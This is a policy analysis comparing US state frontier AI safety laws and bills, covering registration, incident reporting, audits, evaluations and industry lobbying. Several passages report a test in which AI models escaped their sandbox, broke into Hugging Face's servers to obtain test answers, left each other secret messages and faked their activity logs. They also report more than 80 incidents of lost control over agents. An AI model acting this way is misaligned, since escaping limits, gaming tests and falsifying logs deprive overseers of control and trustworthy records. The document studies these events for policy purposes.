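The registration portal opened on 10 November, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to use it. For failing to register, DIGIT can charge a developer $1,000 a day, plus an amount equal to the fees it owes. A year's delay would cost $365,000 plus the fees. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) connected the portal with fines of $1 million and $3 million, which are the attorney general's penalties for failures such as not reporting an incident. The attorney general might seek these larger fines for failing to register by arguing that a missing registration statement is also a missing "document", though the act doesn't settle this. A state spokesperson wouldn't tell reporters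 what action the state would take against companies that didn't register.

A week after the portal opened, James announced a unit to enforce the RAISE Act and other AI safety laws, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Cristy Phillips was due to lead the unit, which was still hiring. Hochul also launched a research centre at Binghamton University, backed by $55 million in donations and capital funding. The centre will evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. This could give the state some of the expertise that Anthropic and OpenAI had said state governments lacked, but the act doesn't require developers to give the centre access to their models.

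DIGIT has to publish a list of the developers that register, so anyone will be able to check whether Google is on it.

By then Hochul was talking about making the law stricter. In September she said she would look for ways to build on the RAISE Act, and that the state could investigate safeguards such as a "kill switch" for AI systems, similar to the shutdown requirement in SB 1047. In November, *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) described a proposed second version of the law. It would require independent audits by state-licensed auditors, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop their models, and possibly limit the computing power AI companies could use. SB 53 has none of these requirements, so passing them would undo much of the match with California less than two years after Hochul insisted on it.

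## Whether duties should apply before harm occurs

The parties disagreed most about what a state may do to a developer before any harm occurs. The state could punish the developer for poor precautions, forbid it to release a model, or require it to report warning signs. SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed in June 2025 would have allowed all three, although SB 1047 limited most fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent risk. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act have no release ban and a much narrower reporting duty.

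Even SB 53 creates some duties that apply before any harm. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, which sets SB 53's penalties, a large developer can owe up to $1 million if it doesn't publish a required document or "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". But California can't penalise a developer for promising too little in that framework. The main dispute is therefore over who decides, before a disaster, which precautions are good enough.

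Anthropic wanted developers to choose their own safety measures and courts to judge those choices after harm occurred. OpenAI wanted the federal government to decide which measures to require, and the trade associations preferred to punish whoever misused a model. Google hasn't publicly explained its view on the question.

### Reasons to wait

A developer can't foresee everything people will do with a general-purpose model, or everything the model will do by itself. The California State Assembly's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes a July 2026 test in which OpenAI measured how well two of its models could hack. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but the models found an unknown flaw in the connection between the two. They inferred that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI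 models, might hold the answers to the test, and broke into its servers to get them.

A company that tests hacking ability has an obvious reason to worry about escapes in general, even if it would be harsh to punish OpenAI for failing to predict that exact route. The objection is also weak against reporting duties, because a developer can report an event it didn't predict.

Another reason to wait is that there are no agreed standards for judging precautions. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that AI changes too fast for prescriptive rules to keep up, and that compulsory transparency is therefore the right starting point. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on SB 53, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which a state may entrench rules that don't work if it acts too early, but may leave people exposed to serious risks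 if it waits.

SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by collecting evidence. Developers choose and disclose their own precautions, and the state uses what it learns to write better rules later. The plan is sensible, but it depends on the state hearing about the most informative incidents.

Early reports might also be too numerous to be useful. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53, told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the state alleges that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of AI agents during testing. That figure covers only one company and one kind of incident, but a state office could handle several times as many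 reports. A looser definition of a reportable incident, such as any behaviour that no user requested, could produce far more.

The complaint that reports say too little is better founded. SB 53 requires a report to give only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) lists what such a report on the Hugging Face break-in could leave out, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what the models had been told to do, and how long OpenAI took to notice.

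They argued for giving agencies the power to investigate and to specify what reports must contain. To limit the burden, a developer could send a brief notice during an emergency and a full account later, and less urgent incidents could go into periodic reports. They also warned that if reports were tied to risk assessments with no minimum requirements, a developer could avoid reporting by doing fewer or worse assessments.

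### Reasons to act early

A fine can't undo a catastrophe, and SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is a thousandth of the $1 billion in property damage that the law uses to define a catastrophic risk. Lawsuits could cost a developer far more, but only up to what it can pay, and no company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic. Alphabet could pay for much more damage than a start-up could, so the threat of a lawsuit probably influences Google more than it influences smaller developers.

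Supporters of early duties also say that only the developer can see the warning signs. In 2024 the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection cited an open letter in which AI company employees complained that their employers had only "weak obligations" to share what they knew about risks.

The Hugging Face case partly contradicts this. KQED reported that Hugging Face noticed and stopped the break-in without OpenAI's help, and that OpenAI traced it to its own tests only days later. But Hugging Face could see only that an AI agent was attacking it. OpenAI had the records that could show the attack came from its own models, one of them unreleased. According to Mission Local, OpenAI has also acknowledged detecting irregular activity as early as May. A warning to the state then would have been much more useful than one in late July. If an escaped model doesn't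 damage anyone else's systems, outsiders may never learn of it.

The reasons to wait are strongest against a release ban and much weaker against a duty to report. If the state wrongly blocks a model, people lose a useful product, and there is no agreed test for deciding which models to block. An unnecessary report takes some staff time and creates some risk of leaking secrets, but it doesn't stop the developer from doing anything. It is therefore consistent to oppose SB 1047's ban and still want developers to report near misses.

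### Using a published framework in court

Under a middle course, developers would publish their own safety frameworks, and courts would consider a framework's quality if a catastrophe followed. Suppose a developer promised to test once a year whether its models could help someone make biological weapons, while its competitors tested every new model, and someone then used an untested model to make such a weapon. In court, the developer would have to explain why its framework was weaker than its competitors'. Knowing this, it would have a reason to write a better one, and no official would have to decide in advance how much testing was enough.

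Anthropic proposed this in 2024, and Wiener added a version to SB 1047, but SB 53 has nothing similar. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* (2025) notes that SB 53 doesn't make developers liable for what others do with their models. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, and another California law signed in 2025, AB 316, stops a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. A victim's lawyers might well use a published framework as evidence, but SB 53 doesn't specify how much weight courts should give it.

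Since the state can fine a large developer only for breaking its promises, a cautious lawyer might advise promising less. A clear rule that weak frameworks count against developers in court would encourage stronger ones. Even with that rule, liability does little about near misses, because nobody can sue for an injury that hasn't happened.

There is slight evidence that developers will restrain themselves. Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused some internal work on its upcoming Astra model until security was stronger, after concluding that the model had crossed a critical safety threshold. But the pause came less than a month after the Hugging Face disclosure, so public scrutiny may have influenced the decision more than any written policy did.

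### A stolen model under the four texts

Suppose a hacker copies the weights of Google's best Gemini model, and Google discovers the theft on a Monday morning. The hacker can run the model and fine-tune it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and Google can't switch off the copy. Nobody has been harmed yet. The table assumes that all four texts cover the model.

| Text | Must Google report the theft? | To whom and when | Could the state act now? |
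| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047 | Yes, if it demonstrably increases the risk of critical harm | Attorney general, within 72 hours | Yes, if Google violated the bill: a court order, plus fines if the violation posed an imminent risk |
| RAISE Act, as passed | Yes, if there is demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm | Attorney general and homeland security division, within 72 hours | Yes, if Google's safeguards were inadequate: fines or a court order |
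| SB 53 | No | No deadline applies | Only if Google broke another duty, such as following its own framework |
| RAISE Act, as amended | No | No deadline applies | Only if Google broke another duty, such as following its own framework |

SB 1047 counted theft of model weights among its "artificial intelligence safety incidents" if the theft "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm". According to the law blog Inside Global Tech, the final bill's 72-hour reporting period began when the developer learned of an incident or reasonably believed that one had occurred. If Google had learned of such a theft on a Monday morning, it would have had until Thursday morning to report it.

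SB 1047 also required developers to protect their models against unauthorised access. If Google's security had been inadequate, the attorney general could have asked a court to order improvements, but a fine would have required an imminent threat to public safety. The state could probably have shown such a threat if someone had stolen a model to plan an attack, but perhaps not if a competitor had stolen it to copy Google's technology.

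The RAISE Act as passed set a very similar condition for thefts, "demonstrable evidence" of a higher risk (quoted by the law firm Hunton in *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*). Google might have argued that a particular theft didn't meet this test, but it would have struggled to argue this about a theft of its most capable model. Willkie (2025), another law firm, notes that developers had to report such thefts to both the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. New York could also have fined Google for inadequate safeguards without showing that the danger was imminent, so on this point the act was stricter than SB 1047.

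Under SB 53, by contrast, theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it "results in death or bodily injury", in the words of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Google would not have to report a theft that had caused neither.

SB 53's emergency rule doesn't fill this gap. It gives a developer 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority about any critical safety incident that "poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury", but the theft of a model doesn't count as a critical safety incident until it has hurt someone. Read literally, the law wouldn't require Google to warn anyone even if the thief announced a plan to use the model in an attack, though Google would presumably call the police anyway.

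If the theft later led to someone's death, Google would have 15 days from discovering this to tell the Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if more people were in imminent danger. This is hard to reconcile with the California Legislature's own findings in *California SB 53* (2025), which state that timely reports are essential so that authorities are "promptly informed of ongoing and emerging risks to public safety".

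California might still be able to penalize Google over the theft itself. SB 53 requires a large developer's framework to describe how it secures unreleased model weights. If Google had promised particular protections but not used them, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million without waiting for anyone to get hurt. The state would first have to find out, perhaps from an employee who works on critical safety risks, since SB 53 protects those employees when they report violations.

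Like SB 53, the amended RAISE Act requires developers to report a theft of model weights only if it results in death or injury, according to the text from the New York State Senate. New York's faster reporting deadline therefore doesn't apply to a theft until someone is hurt. San Francisco Public Press reported that State Senator Andrew Gounardes had written the original clause to avoid this gap in California's law. His spokesperson, Billy Richling, said they considered such a theft "enough of a red flag" to require a report by itself. Gounardes said of Governor Hochul's office, "We could not get them to see our point of view on that."

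### Early warnings in other industries

California requires companies to report stolen customer data even if no one has been harmed. According to Latham & Watkins, SB 446, a 2025 law, gives a company 30 days from discovering a breach to notify the Californians whose personal data an intruder probably obtained. If it notifies more than 500 people, it must send the attorney general a copy within 15 days. A company that lost 600 customers' records would have to notify the state even if no one had misused them, but Google could lose the weights of its best model without having to notify the state.

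The comparison shows that a state can run this kind of early-warning system without banning products or deciding how good a company's security should be, but not that the notices prevent much harm. The main purpose of notifying customers is to let them protect themselves, for example by changing their passwords, but ordinary people can do very little about a stolen AI model. A report about a model would be useful only if the state had experts who could act on it or pass it to a federal agency that could.

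Nuclear power and civil aviation, where an accident can kill many people, have incident reporting systems. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) argues that frontier AI belongs in the same category and needs its own compulsory system, modelled on American practice in such industries. This comparison is good support for reporting duties but much weaker support for release bans. Reactors and aircraft are also better understood than frontier models, so it is easier to tell which of their faults are serious.

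### SB 53's first year

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, but there is little official evidence about how well it works. The Office of Emergency Services doesn't have to publish its first anonymised summary of incidents until 1 January 2027, and California's public records law doesn't cover the individual reports. The public therefore can't tell how many reports the state has received. In August Bauer-Kahan, whose committee handled the bill, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

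The Hugging Face break-in is the best test so far, and the law didn't require a report. The Assembly's background paper quotes a press account that the two models carried out 17,600 hacking actions between 9 and 13 July. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold". The break-in had killed or injured nobody, so it could have qualified only as a case of a model deceiving its developer.

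Arnold and Llerena had already found that category hard to apply in July. The models had got around OpenAI's restrictions, but nobody outside the company knew whether they had tried to hide it. The category also requires evidence of "materially increased catastrophic risk", which they thought was the hardest part to satisfy. In late August, outside investigators from METR reported that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. This made the case for deception much stronger, but it came more than two weeks after Snow's statement. Arnold and Llerena's main criticism of the law is that developers don't have to report until they have established such facts, even though the purpose of a report is to bring them out.

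Both companies voluntarily told the public about the break-in, which counts against the claim that nothing becomes public without a legal duty. Anthropic and Meta disclosed their own incidents soon afterwards. But OpenAI controlled what the outside investigators could examine. They looked at only 18 days of activity and agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked. The state also alleges that OpenAI publicly disclosed only 27 of the 80 or more incidents it acknowledged to investigators.

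Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He is probably right about reporting, since the bill's list of reportable incidents included critical failures of a developer's controls. It is much less certain that the bill would have prevented the attack. Nathan Calvin said that audits and stronger duties could have helped prevent such incidents, but an auditor might have missed the same unknown flaw that OpenAI did. Wiener and Calvin both worked to pass the bill, and Wiener was running for Congress when he spoke to Mission Local.

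There is no public sign that California has fined anyone under SB 53. On 16 November Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, but Xinhua describes the suit as resting on older, more general laws. One prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other covers public nuisances, which interfere with rights that a community shares. Bonta wants a court to make OpenAI change its practices and pay $2,500 for each violation of the business practices law. OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit seemed to single the company out over a problem every major lab had found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

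If Bonta wins, opponents of new duties will have a better argument that existing law already lets a state act before a catastrophe. But he sued four months after OpenAI's models broke into another company, so the case won't show whether those laws could have been applied to OpenAI in May, when it had seen irregular activity but no outsider had yet reported damage.

By then even OpenAI wanted a stronger SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Two days after Bonta sued, Newsom's office announced next steps on "mandatory safety standards and oversight" in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

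## Whether states should share one standard or go further

Companies and trade associations have mostly asked states to keep their frontier AI laws alike, while safety groups want each new law to add to what earlier ones require. In 2026, legislators in Illinois, Massachusetts and New York all tried to go beyond SB 53. If California toughens SB 53, it will no longer match the New York law copied from it.

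### The case against a patchwork

Developers sell the same frontier model in every state. California already requires Google to publish and follow a safety framework for its Gemini models. If another state requires the same thing, Google files more paperwork but takes no new precautions, and the public learns nothing new. If the other state requires something stricter, Google will probably follow the stricter rule everywhere, since training a separate Gemini for one state would make no sense. That state's legislature then imposes its policy on the whole country.

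Business groups tend to put more weight on cost. The International Center for Law & Economics argues that conflicting state rules of any kind prevent economies of scale, which raises prices and reduces choice. In *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals*, Tomkowitz (2026) told New York's City Council on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that the ten AI bills before it would create "overlapping liability structures" and require companies to meet standards that nobody had written yet. Tomkowitz also asked the council to consider whether it needed the bills now that the state had the RAISE Act.

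States may also measure different things. The Cato Institute's *Testimony re bills related artificial intelligence algorithms* warned Massachusetts that AI tests go out of date almost as soon as researchers introduce them, so the state's results would almost certainly be inconsistent with those of other states. The same Gemini model might look safe in one state's report and dangerous in another's. That would be confusing, though the public may learn more from two evaluators who disagree than from one.

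Much of this applies better to AI laws in general than to frontier laws. The Chamber's testimony cited the worries of New York's small businesses, but the main duties in the frontier laws apply only to companies with over $500 million in revenue. The law firm Akerman estimates that the Illinois law covers perhaps a dozen companies.

### A floor or a ceiling

Supporters of stricter laws agree that an exact copy of SB 53 adds little. As Lapowsky explained, SB 53 puts duties on the company itself, unlike a privacy law, which gives rights only to residents of the state that passed it. Anyone in the country can read the framework that Google publishes to comply with SB 53. One of Lapowsky's unnamed sources saw little difference between Hochul signing a copy of SB 53 and vetoing the RAISE Act.

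Unlike the companies, they conclude that a second state should pass a law only if it goes further than the first. A source told Lapowsky that SB 53 "was always meant to be a floor" and that copying it would make it "suddenly become the ceiling". The worry is mostly political. Once several states have the same law, companies can object to a stricter bill because it is different, without showing that its new duties are a bad idea.

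Copies of California's law have some value. Each gives another attorney general the power to enforce the same duties, and keeps those duties in force if California repeals its law. They may also influence Congress, where two members have drafted a federal bill based on the states' laws, according to Dunne (2026) in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. Dunne also expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their customers are. Legislators estimate that California, New York and Illinois make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026).

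There is some evidence of a limit to how strict a state bill can be and still pass. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

### Do the enacted laws conflict?

The main duties in the three enacted laws don't seem to conflict in the strict sense that a company can't obey one law without breaking another. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the Illinois law as closely following the definitions and thresholds of the other two. The table shows what all three will require of a large developer such as Google once the last of the Illinois duties begins in 2028. The Illinois details come partly from Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency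 standards* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*.

| Duty | California | New York | Illinois | What Google would have to do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Write one framework that covers all three lists of subjects |
| Critical safety incidents | Report in 15 days | Report in 72 hours | Report in 72 hours, to two agencies | Send much the same report to four offices within 72 hours |
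| Risks from internal use | Send summaries to the state | Send summaries to the state | Send summaries to the state | Send similar summaries to three offices |
| Registration and fees | No | Yes | No | Register in New York |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly | Hire an auditor |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Face a separate fine in each state |

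Most of the duties overlap, though New York adds registration and Illinois adds an audit. The overlapping duties add little expense once a company has done the work for one state. Failing to report one incident could bring fines totaling $3 million across the three states, or $7 million for a repeat offender. Even $7 million is at most 1.4% of a large developer's annual revenue.

The claim about cost is weak under the current laws, but it could become stronger if three attorneys general interpret the same words differently or New York's new office uses its power to add its own reporting rules. Legislators have already accepted part of the argument within their own states. Illinois reserves AI regulation for the state, and SB 53 also limits local rules.

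### Illinois's audit requirement

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, call it a significant step beyond the California and New York laws because it requires annual independent audits. The act also has stronger rules on internal channels for whistleblowers. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits start a year later.

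The auditor checks whether a developer has complied with the law and kept its own promises. Suppose Google promises in its framework to test every new Gemini model for its ability to help make biological weapons. The auditor would look for evidence that Google had run those tests. It wouldn't have to repeat them or decide whether Google should have promised more. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that supported the bill, complained that AI companies "grade their own homework" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*, a WIRED article reposted by askhoma). Under the new law an auditor will check their work, but the companies will still set most of the standards they are checked against.

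OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. Google, Meta and xAI didn't immediately respond to reporters' questions about it, according to press coverage quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Illinois passes landmark legislation requiring AI safety audits*. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* notes that NetChoice, CCIA and the Chamber of Progress, which Google helps fund, opposed it. NetChoice said in its testimony that its views aren't necessarily those of its members.

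### Who would audit the developers?

NetChoice (2026) made the fullest case against compulsory audits in that testimony, telling an Illinois House committee in May that frontier safety auditing had no recognised standards, certified auditors or established methods. The bill required audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but none had been written for this field, and the bill didn't assign anyone to write them. A company that couldn't find a qualified auditor might still face a fine of up to $3 million.

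NetChoice also said that auditors couldn't measure compliance with vague rules. It described the bill as banning the release of models that posed an "unreasonable catastrophic risk", and asked whether a 0.1% chance of catastrophe would be reasonable, or 0.01%. That's a good question about a release ban, though Davis Wright Tremaine doesn't mention a ban among the signed law's most notable additions. Vagueness about risk is much less of a problem when auditors check whether a company kept its promises, because they can establish whether Google ran a test on the date it said it did without knowing how much risk is acceptable.

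The lack of auditors is a more serious objection, but there may never be many until a law requires audits, because few firms would otherwise have a reason to train staff for the work. NetChoice wanted Illinois to commission a study and begin audits only once the auditors and standards existed. Illinois instead gave firms almost 18 months after the signing to prepare. Wisor expected the large accounting firms to do most of the audits, according to ClawdBytes' *Illinois lawmakers just passed America's strongest AI safety bill* (2026), a summary of WIRED's reporting, though smaller research groups such as METR could do some. Accountants know how to check a company's records and internal controls, but they would have to hire people who understand frontier models.

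One sceptic told an Illinois committee that he saw nothing in the bill to stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. WTTW News' *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances* reported that legislators then clarified who could do the audits and what they should include, and postponed them from 2027 to 2028. Anthropic was among those that had recommended or requested the changes. TechNet's representative, Ninia Linero, still objected that the bill would force private auditors to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. No state agency will license the auditors, so their quality will depend largely on whom the developers choose.

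### Massachusetts and evaluations of the models

Massachusetts may go further than Illinois. On 24 July its Senate passed a $575.4 million economic development package that includes AI rules, according to the Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The package's yearly audit clause is worded much like Illinois's, so one audit might satisfy both states. The package would also make developers hire outsiders to evaluate the models themselves, which no state yet requires.

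The Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to the package, would require a large developer to publish a report on its models' catastrophic risks at least every 180 days. The report would have to cover a model that the developer used only internally if that model was much more capable than any the developer had released.

An outside evaluator would then:

- make its own assessment of each type of catastrophic risk;
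- assess how far the models could automate AI research, and whether this made the risks greater;
- say whether it disagreed with the developer's report, and whether the developer had hidden too much of it from the public.

The evaluator would have access to the developer's most capable models and unredacted documents. The developer could protect its secrets by limiting note-taking and making the evaluator read documents on its premises. The evaluator would publish its findings within 30 days of giving them to the developer.

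Developers would have to engage an evaluator within 30 days of each risk report and have an evaluation at least every 120 days. These intervals are awkward to combine because a developer that published its report every 180 days would need another evaluation between reports, or about four a year, while one that published every 120 days could manage with three.

The developer could pay the evaluator market rates, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator may still go easy on a client to keep its business. The amendment tries to reduce this risk by making evaluators disclose to the attorney general their funding and recent work for the developer, and by letting the attorney general publish ratings of how rigorous they were. The attorney general would also set standards for evaluators' qualifications and explore whether to license them.

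### The companies divide over Massachusetts

Anthropic called the Massachusetts proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country", according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Anthropic's later federal draft, by contrast, would have let evaluators certify themselves. OpenAI wanted Massachusetts to copy Illinois. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, compared Illinois's audit to a yearly car inspection that checks the brake lights and windscreen wipers. He said the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. He also warned that they would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect people against the risks that worried legislators.

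The engine comparison is partly fair. If an evaluation took close to ten weeks, the upper limit for safety testing that Chris Painter of METR gave in 2024, evaluators would be at work for more than half of every 120-day period. But the Massachusetts legislators want to know whether the engine is about to explode, and inspecting the brake lights wouldn't tell them. Fowler's warning about delays is weaker, because the amendment doesn't require developers to wait for an evaluation before releasing a model.

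OpenAI objected mainly to differences between state laws. In August it told legislators that "fragmented oversight" would be an "unhappy result", according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*. Eight months earlier, Tech:NYC had asked New York to match California. OpenAI was now asking Massachusetts to match Illinois, whose law is stricter than California's. The common standard had risen, which counts against the fear that it would become a permanent ceiling, but only because Illinois hadn't settled for California's version.

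Google also opposed the Massachusetts evaluations, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*. This appears to be Google's first known position on a state frontier safety bill since SB 1047. Shopifreaks' *Anthropic backs a Massachusetts AI bill requiring independent model evaluations* (2026), a short summary of The Information's article, reports that Google objected because no testing standards exist yet, which would leave both the results and a developer's compliance uncertain. No letter or statement by Google itself has surfaced, so it is unclear whether Google asked legislators to drop the evaluations, delay them until there were standards, or copy Illinois.

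Google is right about the standards, and the amendment's timetable makes the problem worse. Evaluations could start as early as 1 January 2027, but the attorney general would have a year after the act took effect to set standards for evaluators. Those standards would cover who could do evaluations but might not settle which tests to run, so two competent evaluators might test the same Gemini model differently and disagree about how dangerous it was.

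The complaint about compliance is less convincing. Under the amendment, Google would comply by hiring an independent evaluator, giving it access, answering its questions and linking to its report. Google wouldn't break the law if the evaluator found a model dangerous, and Ryan reported that the state couldn't use the findings to halt development. A damning report could still drive away customers or help someone suing Google.

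Google's objection also fits its proposal for a national, industry-based regulator, which could agree on tests before anyone had to use them. The Massachusetts bill would let evaluators develop their methods after evaluations had begun. Google DeepMind already tests its own models without an agreed standard, but publishing an outside evaluator's conclusions based on imperfect tests is a bigger step.

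The bill may not survive in any form. The state House had passed its own version, without frontier AI rules, by 148 votes to 2 on 8 July. Six legislators have been negotiating a joint text since 30 July (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). One of them, Senator Barry Finegold, sponsored the AI rules. He said at an Axios event in October that regulating AI should be a federal priority but that states should step in (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*).

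Another negotiator is Aaron Michlewitz, who chairs the House's budget committee. Anthropic employees gave him about $9,000 in August, during the negotiations, and gave House Speaker Ron Mariano nearly $10,000, according to NewBostonPost's *Anthropic Employees Give Ron Mariano Nearly $10,000* (2026). The negotiators still had no agreement on 3 December, when Michlewitz said legislators might not finish all twelve bills then in negotiation. The bill expires unless both houses pass a joint text by 5 January 2027. Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her own proposal, would also have to accept them.

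### The second RAISE Act

In late October 2026, Gounardes and Assembly Member Jordan Wright introduced a second RAISE Act in New York that is stricter than the Illinois law or the Massachusetts bill. According to Fox-Sowell, it would cover frontier developers that had spent more than $1 billion over three years developing their models. They would have to report every quarter on how much of their AI research they had automated, and tell the state within 72 hours if that automation or a model's risk increased significantly. Independent examiners would check their safety practices and risk assessments.

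| | Illinois law | Massachusetts Senate bill | Second RAISE Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What outsiders check | Whether the developer complies with the law and its own framework | The same, plus how dangerous the models are | Safety practices and risk assessments |
| Who decides which outsiders qualify | No licensing body | Attorney general sets standards and explores licensing | State licenses examiners |
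| Powers over a dangerous model | No new power based on the audit | No power to halt development because of the findings | State can limit computing power; attorney general can seek a court order |
| Status in early December 2026 | Signed; audits start in 2028 | In negotiation between the two houses | Introduced |

State licences would answer the complaint about the next-door neighbour. Ben Snyder of Encode, which supports the bill, told Fox-Sowell that examiners need the same technical background as a company's own researchers, or companies could "run circles around them". Such examiners are hard to find. Many of the people who know frontier models best work for the developers or used to, so strict independence rules could leave very few candidates.

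The $1 billion test would also bring back the differences in definition that New York removed in March. A start-up that had spent $1.2 billion but earned only $50 million would have every duty under the second RAISE Act but few under the current one. The sponsors want to cover well-funded companies that haven't released a product yet. Google would presumably be covered either way, but it would have to track a different set of duties.

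New York's regulator, DIGIT, could also limit the computing power a developer uses for training and for automated AI research, if necessary to reduce catastrophic risk. The patchwork argument is strongest here. If DIGIT restricted the training of the next Gemini model, people in every other state would get a weaker model or wait longer for it, despite having no vote in New York. Google could obey the order without breaking California's law, so the two laws still wouldn't strictly conflict. Courts would probably have to decide whether New York could limit training in another state's data centres.

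Supporters can reply that a dangerous model trained in Texas could harm New Yorkers as easily as one trained in Albany, and that Congress hasn't passed a law to protect them. That's a good reason to give someone this power, but a weaker reason to give it to a single state, especially one whose regulator hired its first full-time employee in September.

The penalties would be much larger than New York's current ones. BKReader's *New York Lawmakers Crack Down on AI* reported a maximum of $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. A first violation lasting 30 days could therefore cost $30 million, compared with $1 million under the current act.

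No public response to the bill has surfaced from Google, the other large developers or Tech:NYC. They may not have needed to respond yet, since the bill was still in the Senate Rules Committee in early November. If it doesn't pass before the legislature's two-year term ends in December, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

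## How far the lobbying shaped the laws

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act are much weaker than the earlier bills, and critics usually blame lobbying. That charge combines three claims: that the laws came closer to what the industry asked for, that lobbying caused the change, and that Google's part in the lobbying mattered.

Comparing lobbyists' dated requests with the final texts is enough to show whether the laws matched what they asked for. Showing that lobbying changed the laws requires some evidence that legislators or governors would have acted differently without it, such as an early draft or a participant's account. Showing that Google in particular mattered would require finding a change that Google wanted and that the rest of the industry wouldn't have won without Google.

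There is good evidence that lobbying caused some of the changes to SB 1047. In June 2024, the staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted the California Chamber of Commerce's complaint that the shutdown requirement would make it hard to publish models openly, then narrowed the requirement. Consumer Watchdog reported that the August amendments followed suggestions from Anthropic, and Wiener said much the same. No evidence as clear has surfaced for the late changes to SB 53 or for Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act.

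### Requests and outcomes

The table compares the industry's main requests with the laws as they now stand. Most of the 2024 requests come from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and its coalition asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. In May 2024, a coalition letter published by SIIA (2024), a software trade association, also told senators that the federal government was already dealing with the issue. The requests on SB 53 come from the Chamber coalition's July 2025 letter, and those on the RAISE Act from NetChoice and Tech:NYC. Google has given money to the Chamber, NetChoice and Tech:NYC, but the changes Google itself wanted aren't public.

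| Request or objection | Bill | Outcome | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Veto the bill | SB 1047 | Newsom vetoed it | Met |
| Don't hold developers liable for other people's misuse | SB 1047 | SB 53 creates no new liability for harm | Met |
| Drop the checks on cloud customers | SB 1047 | SB 53 has none | Met |
| Drop the shutdown requirement | SB 1047 | SB 53 has none | Met |
| Regulate uses of AI instead of development | SB 1047 | Both states regulate developers | Refused |
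| Define covered models by capability or risk instead of size | SB 1047, SB 53 | Both states use computing power and revenue | Refused |
| Leave the subject to the federal government | SB 1047 | Both states passed laws | Refused |
| Leave contractors out of the definition of "employee" | SB 53 | Contractors have no protection under the law | Met |
| Narrow the list of reportable incidents | SB 53 | Theft of model weights counts only after a death or injury | Met |
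| Make developers disclose less | SB 53 | Frameworks are public, but assessments of internal use are confidential | Partly met |
| Allow 60 days to correct a violation | SB 53 | No such period, though the maximum penalty fell | Refused |
| Veto the bill | RAISE Act | Hochul signed it with changes | Refused |
| "Unreasonable risk" is too vague a standard | RAISE Act | The ban on releasing unreasonably risky models is gone | Met |
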